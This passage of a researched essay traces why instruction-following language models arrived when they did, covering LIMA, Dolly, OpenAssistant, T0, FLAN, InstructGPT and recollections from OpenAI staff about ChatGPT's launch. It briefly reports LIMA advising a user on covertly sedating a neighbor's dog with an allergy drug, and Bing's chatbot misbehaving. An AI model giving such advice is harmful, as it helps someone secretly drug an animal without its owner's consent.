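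The thousand examples total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the 623,000 in OpenAI's 14,378 demonstrations, because the answers are much longer. The saving came from using mostly text that people had already written for the public. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves, which come to about 50,000 words, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI's labelers wrote.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Google Bard's 58%, and text-davinci-003's 65%. These figures include ties, so LIMA lost to GPT-4 and Claude more than half the time. It did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

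The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. Half were excellent, and six failed to follow the prompt. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data, but on 20 that did not, LIMA still gave excellent answers to 45% and failed on 20%. It was less reliable on harmful requests. Its training data included only 13 refusals, and when a user asked how to secretly sedate a neighbor's barking dog, it gave advice on using an allergy drug.

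### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6.

- *Variety.* 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sites also differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole difference.
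- *Quality.* Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point.
- *Quantity.* Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples by up to 16 times made no difference.

In Self-Instruct, performance kept improving up to about 16,000 instructions, which seems to conflict with the last result. Each of those instructions was a new task with a short and often faulty answer, so adding more of them increases variety and may help a model learn despite the errors. More answers from Stack Exchange add little that the model hasn't already seen. In both cases, the useful amount of data was small enough for almost any research group to afford.

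A few examples of a new kind could also make a large difference. LIMA was first trained on a thousand examples, none of which had more than one exchange, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, 20 of them adapted from comments on Stack Exchange, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

### Whether tuning mainly teaches style

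Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text. On this view, further training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", or roughly, which of its existing writing styles to use. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

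Other researchers have since tested this claim. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier evidence for it was indirect, because a quick method that works doesn't prove that the change in the model is shallow. It describes a way to isolate the superficial part of what a model learns in further training and add only that part to the base model. That part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and avoiding toxic text, but not all of it.

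Critics have also pointed to tasks on which models keep improving with extensive further training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Under this definition, a task is simple for a base model if a short program with access to the model can do it well. The paper applies this measure to mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, using three base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

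When the first instruction-following models could have been built depends on how much further training a model needs to start answering requests. It may need very little, even if it needs a lot to become good at mathematics. Strong evidence for this comes from LIMA and from Anthropic, which in 2021 made a base model behave like an assistant with a prompt of only 14 conversations.

Matching a commercial model takes more than a change of style, but it may not take much more human work. *ALMA* (2024) reports performance close to that of Meta's official Llama 3 Instruct, using the Llama 3 base model, about 5,000 examples and 4,000 judgments of answers. The model generated the rest of its training data over several rounds. Llama 3 is a much stronger base model than anyone had in 2020, so the result is only weak evidence of what the same effort would have achieved then.

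### Employees and volunteers

Two projects in 2023 had people write new answers without hiring labelers. The software company Databricks first released Dolly, a model trained on Alpaca's data. OpenAI's terms ruled out using its models' output to build competing products, so Databricks needed its own data. According to *Free Dolly* (2023), its announcement of the second version, the company took the idea from InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. Databricks asked its more than 5,000 employees to write examples of seven kinds of task, such as brainstorming and summarizing Wikipedia, and told them not to copy from ChatGPT or the web.

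The company doubted that it would get even 10,000 examples from busy people. It promised prizes to the top 20 contributors and published a leaderboard every night, and within a week it had more than 15,000.

At ten minutes each, 15,000 examples take 2,500 hours, about the same as the estimate for OpenAI's demonstrations. The work was very fast, but it was not cheap. Databricks paid for the time through salaries, and at $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for researchers, it would have cost $375,000. The contributors were also a narrow group. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi describes them as mostly male employees of a tech company, with very few doctors or musicians.

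OpenAssistant relied on volunteers from the public. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 small tasks on a website, writing about 153,000 messages in 35 languages and giving 461,000 quality ratings. The project began after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and published its data in April 2023, so collection took less than five months.

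Volunteers played both the person asking and the assistant, and others ranked the replies. They earned points based partly on how other volunteers judged their work. Moderators used a second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", to find people who submitted junk. At two minutes per task, the volunteers gave about 21,000 hours, nearly twice the estimate for OpenAI's demonstrations and rankings. A few very active people did much of this work. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89% identified as male.

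The project was open to the public, and it got prompts more easily than answers. Volunteers liked writing opening prompts so much that the organizers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 are a single unanswered prompt. The organizers offered more points for writing an assistant's reply, since that took more thought and often some research.

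The technology both projects needed already existed in 2020. Any large company could have run a similar contest, and BigScience recruited volunteers in 2021. But OpenAssistant's volunteers had seen ChatGPT and wanted a free version of it. In 2020 hardly anyone had used a model like that, so such a project probably would not have attracted 13,500 volunteers. Paying people ordinary wages would have been a more dependable way to get the work done.

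### The objection from hindsight

Zhou and colleagues knew what a good assistant's answer looked like when they built LIMA in 2023, because they had ChatGPT and several other assistants to learn from, along with years of research on what kind of data helps. A group in 2020 would have had to decide how long answers should be, whether to acknowledge the question, and which requests to cover without earlier assistants to learn from. LIMA was cheap partly because Zhou and colleagues knew which thousand examples to write. They also warn that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

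The objection has some force, but a group didn't need to choose perfectly. Leaving out the filters lowered the score by only half a point on a six-point scale. Anthropic's 14 conversations worked well enough a year before ChatGPT, without any refinement. The style of a helpful assistant was apparently not hard to guess, at least for people who had worked with GPT-3. Self-Instruct's answers had no particular style, and nearly half of its examples were faulty.

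A second form of the objection is that later base models could need fewer examples than GPT-3 did. LLaMA trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as GPT-3. Its training text included Stack Exchange, the source of 400 of LIMA's examples, so it already contained many questions followed by careful answers. A later base model may also have been trained on chatbot conversations that people posted online, which could further reduce the number of examples it needs. This applies less to LLaMA than to newer models, because most of LLaMA's text came from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020.

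Databricks' first Dolly gives some evidence about an older base model. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on Alpaca's data for 30 minutes on one machine. GPT-J dates from May 2021, according to Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models. Before training, it responded to a request for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe with what looks like an online discussion about him. Afterwards, it wrote a letter. When asked for five science fiction books, it gave a numbered list, although the list included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

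The company chose these examples itself and did not measure how often the model succeeded. The data also came from text-davinci-003, so the experiment doesn't show that the data was available earlier. But it suggests that a much smaller model from 2021 could learn to follow instructions from a modest number of examples, even if its answers were poor.

Self-Instruct answers this form of the objection better because it used GPT-3 itself. It doesn't show that a thousand good examples would have been enough for GPT-3, since Wang and colleagues trained it on either 175 human-written tasks or thousands of generated ones. The most direct test would be to fine-tune the original GPT-3 on LIMA's thousand examples. OpenAI withdrew that model from its service in January 2024, so only OpenAI could now run it.

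A group in 2020 also wouldn't have known how many examples to collect, but it could have found out by trying. A thousand carefully written examples, at half an hour each, would have taken 500 hours and cost $7,500 at $15 an hour. Five failed attempts would have cost $37,500, about as much as the estimated wages for all of OpenAI's demonstrations.

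## Ideas, model size and research priorities as competing explanations

Even if instruction data was affordable in 2020, a group still had to think of collecting it, have a base model good enough to learn from it, and prioritize this work over its other projects. Researchers had published most parts of the method before GPT-3 appeared, and a public base model from 2019 was large enough for a rough version of it. People who worked at OpenAI mostly describe a change in their interests. GPT-3 convinced them that language models were worth working on, and they took another two years to see how much the public wanted to talk to one.

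### The parts of the method before GPT-3

In June 2018, Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce described a single model for ten language tasks in *The Natural Language Decathlon*. They turned every task into a question about a text. To get a summary, they asked "What is the summary?", and to classify a review's sentiment, they asked whether it was positive or negative. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", the model's accuracy fell only slightly.

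For many of the tasks the question never changed, so the model could use it as a label for the task without relying on its meaning. McCann and colleagues also trained the model almost from scratch, so it learned little beyond the ten datasets.

OpenAI's researchers cited this work in their February 2019 paper on GPT-2 as evidence that one model could learn many tasks described in words. But they suggested that a language model could learn the same tasks from web text, without anyone marking which part was the answer. That idea led to GPT-3 and few-shot prompting. So at least one group with a strong base model and a large budget knew about training on tasks phrased as questions and chose to pursue something else.

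In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on people's choices between outputs. Each of their models performed only one task, so none had to read an instruction. A month later, Google released T5, which it had trained on many tasks at once, each marked with a tag such as "summarize:". A team that replaced the tags with sentences and tested the model on tasks left out of training would have had something close to T0. Two years later, Sanh and colleagues built T0 from a version of T5 that Google had trained for about a tenth longer, using next-word prediction.

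Two papers from late 2020 tested whether models could follow instructions. For *The Turking Test*, Avia Efrat and Omer Levy gave GPT-2 the kind of instructions that crowdworkers receive, along with much easier ones, such as copying a particular word from a sentence. GPT-2 did badly on all of them and often wrote text that didn't attempt the task. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Orion Weller and colleagues trained T5 on questions that each described a task, then tested it on new ones. T5 scored 12% on a strict measure that counted only the tasks it got mostly right. This was a form of instruction tuning, though every task was a question about a passage. The paper came out two months before OpenAI's first InstructGPT model.

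When GPT-3 appeared, nobody seems to have published a plan to collect the requests people might make of a model and pay others to write the answers. Such a plan needed no new algorithm, because researchers had been fine-tuning pretrained language models since 2018. But someone had to see a request for a poem and a request for a sentiment label as examples of the same task. Academic groups had little reason to do so, since a program can't score a poem, while OpenAI gained a reason as soon as customers began to struggle with GPT-3.

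### Whether a smaller model could have learned to follow instructions

OpenAI first tried human feedback on language models in 2017, but the models weren't good enough. Paul Christiano (2023), who led much of this work until early 2021, recounts it in an essay defending the research and a discussion with critics. A colleague built a prototype with LSTMs, the usual kind of language model before transformers, but the results gave the team little reason to continue. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language by mid-2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

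Some of the more ambitious methods he wanted to build on top of RLHF still didn't work well with GPT-3. He had expected them to become interesting at around 7 billion parameters, but was off by a factor of about a hundred.

Simple instruction following needs a much smaller model, but the published results seem to disagree about how small, and Google's researchers got different answers at different times. A year after FLAN, Chung, Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,836 tasks, using both T5 and PaLM, a newer Google model (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022). The table compares their results with those of earlier projects.

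| Tuned model | Parameters | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.4 to 8 billion | Unseen academic tasks | Worse than the base model |
| FLAN | 68 and 137 billion | Unseen academic tasks | Better than the base model |
| T0 | 11 billion | Unseen academic tasks | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | 0.8 billion | Unseen academic tasks | Scored 48, compared with 30 for an untuned T5 of 11 billion |
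| Flan-T5 | 0.8 billion | Multiple-choice knowledge test | Rose from 25% to 45% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8 billion | Multiple-choice knowledge test | Rose from 24% to 49% |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | Customers' requests | Labelers preferred it to GPT-3 with 175 billion |

Wei and colleagues suspected that a small model uses up its capacity on the training tasks and has none left for new ones. Flan-PaLM is evidence against this, because training on far more tasks should have made the problem worse but did not.

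Sanh and colleagues pointed to T0's more varied templates and to its base model, which had first learned to fill gaps in text. They considered this better early training than predicting the next word. But the type of base model can't be the whole explanation either, since PaLM, like FLAN's base model, learned only by next-word prediction. The number and variety of training tasks fit the results best.

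Even so, the knowledge test probably makes tuning look more effective than it was. The untuned models did no better than guessing among the four choices, and some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The InstructGPT result differs largely because of how OpenAI tested the models. On classification tasks, Wei and colleagues had the base model choose among the permitted answers, so failing to behave like an assistant didn't lower its score. OpenAI's labelers judged whatever GPT-3 wrote, including replies that only added more requests, and a small model that attempts the task will usually beat a large one that doesn't. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also benefited from a 6-billion-parameter reward model during RLHF. Its win over GPT-3 suggests that quite a small model can learn to attempt what people ask, although it certainly stored less knowledge.

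The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, slightly more than the small InstructGPT model. But GPT-2 was a weaker base. It had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, or very roughly 10 billion tokens, while the small InstructGPT model started from a version of GPT-3 that had trained on 300 billion tokens.

In *LaMini-LM* (2023), Minghao Wu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 and other small models on 2.58 million instructions with answers from the model behind ChatGPT. They reported results comparable to those of models nearly ten times as large. Those answers did not exist in 2019, but the experiment suggests that GPT-2 was large enough to learn to follow instructions.

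In 2019, T5 would have been a better model to tune than GPT-2. It was public and had seven times as many parameters, and almost all of T0's training datasets already existed. A tuned T5 could have classified text, answered questions about a passage and written short summaries. But it would have been poor at writing more generally, which OpenAI's customers later requested most. An instruction-following model was therefore possible in 2019 despite the shortage of large models, though that shortage may well have prevented one that many people would have used.

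John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, is more optimistic. In an interview summarized in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he estimates that a few people with full hindsight could have matched GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's base model, in 2018 or 2019. He mentions nanoGPT, a training program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine.

But nanoGPT runs on modern hardware and reproduces GPT-2, which is far less capable than GPT-3.5. According to figures Willison (2026) quotes for a related project, nanochat, training GPT-2 took 32 of Google's chips a week in 2019, while one machine with eight current processors can now train a slightly better model in about three hours. Researchers with hindsight could have used the better methods behind part of that improvement, but they would still have lacked today's processors. Schulman's estimate is more convincing for a rough assistant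 than for one as good as ChatGPT.

### What people at OpenAI remember

Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 had not fully persuaded him that language models would change everything. He and his team turned to language models only after GPT-3. He described the first instruction-following models as an attempt to make base models easier to prompt. Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, gave a similar account in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, beginning with how excited people were about using GPT-3.

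If these accounts are right, GPT-3 gave researchers both a base model and a reason to work on the problem. A tuned T5 might not have given them that reason.

Christiano had been writing since 2015 about his own reason for the work, which was to learn whether human judgments could make AI systems do what people want. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train a system on costly human judgments. The belief that this data cost too much may have been enough to delay the work. But by 2019 OpenAI had paid for 60,000 choices between summaries, so this belief can't explain much of its delay after GPT-3.

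Christiano also thinks that someone else would have developed RLHF for language models if his team had not. He names Schulman, who already specialized in reinforcement learning and would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway. A critic replied in the discussion of Christiano's essay that by January 2023 no other lab focused on building more capable models had its own RLHF program except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

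DeepMind's Sparrow is weak evidence against the critic, because Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior authors, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. RLHF seems to have spread mainly through people who had worked together. But instruction tuning without RLHF would probably have appeared soon even without any one group's work, since Google, BigScience and AI2 all published versions of it in 2021, before OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper.

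The two sides also disagreed about whether RLHF was necessary. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good written dialogues, and that earlier chatbots failed because their base models were so much weaker. His critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT and which some people guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. But Bing's chatbot also searched the web, which gave users another way to provoke it. The question doesn't apply to the first InstructGPT model, because OpenAI used no comparisons to train it.

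### Why a chat product came later

ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the first InstructGPT model. According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI had an early sign of demand. In Sequoia's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Building the 'Core AI Subscription' for Your Life* (2025), he recalls that people loved talking to GPT-3 in the Playground, even though it was terrible at chat.

Schulman traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a project that answered questions using a web browser. People want to ask follow-up questions, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. Lenny Bogdonoff, then at OpenAI, remembers the chat interface as one of several the company was trying, including one for completing code. New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) quotes his recollection that most colleagues did not see the chat interface's importance.

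GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and Schulman's team spent most of the year on a chat assistant built on it. GPT-4 finished training in August. Researchers first tuned it with the methods they used for their instruction-following models. Schulman told Patel the results were so exciting that people forgot about chat for a while.

In the fall, Altman and others decided to shelve the chatbot in favor of tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025). They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, remembers a whole executive meeting about whether to release the chatbot. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, he explained that OpenAI was short of processors and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers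 and businesses.

OpenAI had also seen little enthusiasm from its testers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman says OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to use ChatGPT before its release. He expected GPT-4 to be the success and saw ChatGPT mostly as a way to get the computer systems ready for it.

Outside developers could have built a chat product before OpenAI did. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history from MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Altman has said he kept encouraging developers to build a chat product. But for a long time OpenAI's rules barred many of the more interesting kinds of chatbot, which gave developers good reason to build something else.

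All of these people were explaining a famous success after the fact, and some of them credited projects they had worked on with a large part in it. Still, they all agree that the company had a usable model and did not expect the public to care much about it.

Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that conversational training data had a large positive effect on its quality. Schulman thinks the chat format made labelers' work easier. He considers their task with earlier models, continuing a text in a helpful way, poorly defined, but thinks people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. If he is right, OpenAI could have got better data from the same hours of labor by thinking of chat sooner.

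Schulman also doubts that one round of human-written answers would have been enough to make something like ChatGPT, because a model has trouble fitting text that it would not have produced itself. He told Patel that a team without RLHF would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. That would have made ChatGPT harder to copy than its simple interface suggests, but a team could still have built a rougher assistant.

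### Do datasets set the pace of progress?

A more general argument is that AI advances come when suitable datasets become available. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the main algorithm and main dataset behind six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
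| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Same year |
| Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross cautiously concluded that datasets may have been the limiting factor. He suggested that the algorithms for many future advances might already have been published.

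Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay, *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets*. He matched each of four breakthroughs with a new source of data and considered most of the underlying methods old. Deep learning took off with a large collection of labeled images, and transformers made it possible to learn from web text. RLHF added people's judgments of answers, and reasoning models learned from programs that check whether an answer is correct.

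Four or six chosen examples can't establish a general rule, and Wissner-Gross's way of counting makes algorithms look older than datasets. He dated each algorithm from its earliest ancestor but often dated the data from its latest version. For example, he dated GoogLeNet from the first convolutional networks, although its design was new in 2014. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because they had been updated the year before, although Wikipedia had existed for a decade.

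The comparison also leaves out computing power, which had grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* tries to separate these factors by comparing a hundred models on ImageNet, the image collection that GoogLeNet used. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. So although ImageNet is a standard example of a dataset that opened up a field, much of the later progress on it came from new methods.

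A more basic objection is that people build a dataset once they see a need for it. Google gathered its translation text in the same year it used it. A dataset's recent date may then show only that somebody had decided to do the work, and that decision may have depended on a better algorithm, a faster computer or a new customer.

T0 does not fit well with the claim that datasets determined the pace of progress. Nearly all of its data was available almost two years before the model was released, and the templates for the main training mixture took only an estimated 100 hours to write.

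Although InstructGPT looks like a much better example, writing its demonstrations accounts for only a small part of the eight months between the GPT-3 paper and the release of the first version in January 2021. The demonstrations were new and the training method was more than two years old by then, but OpenAI commissioned the demonstrations itself. On the earlier estimate of 2,100 hours, twenty people working full-time could have written them in under three weeks.

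Some of the remaining time went to other work. OpenAI couldn't watch outside customers struggle with a base model until it opened its API in June 2020. Stiennon and colleagues published their summarization results in September, and four of them, including Ouyang, later helped write the InstructGPT paper. If they moved on to the new project at about that time, they had four months to plan the data, work with labelers, and train and test the first model, which is fairly quick.

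OpenAI could have fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations within weeks if it had had them in May 2020. The dataset was a limiting factor in that sense, but OpenAI could have had it earlier at little expense if anyone there had asked for it.
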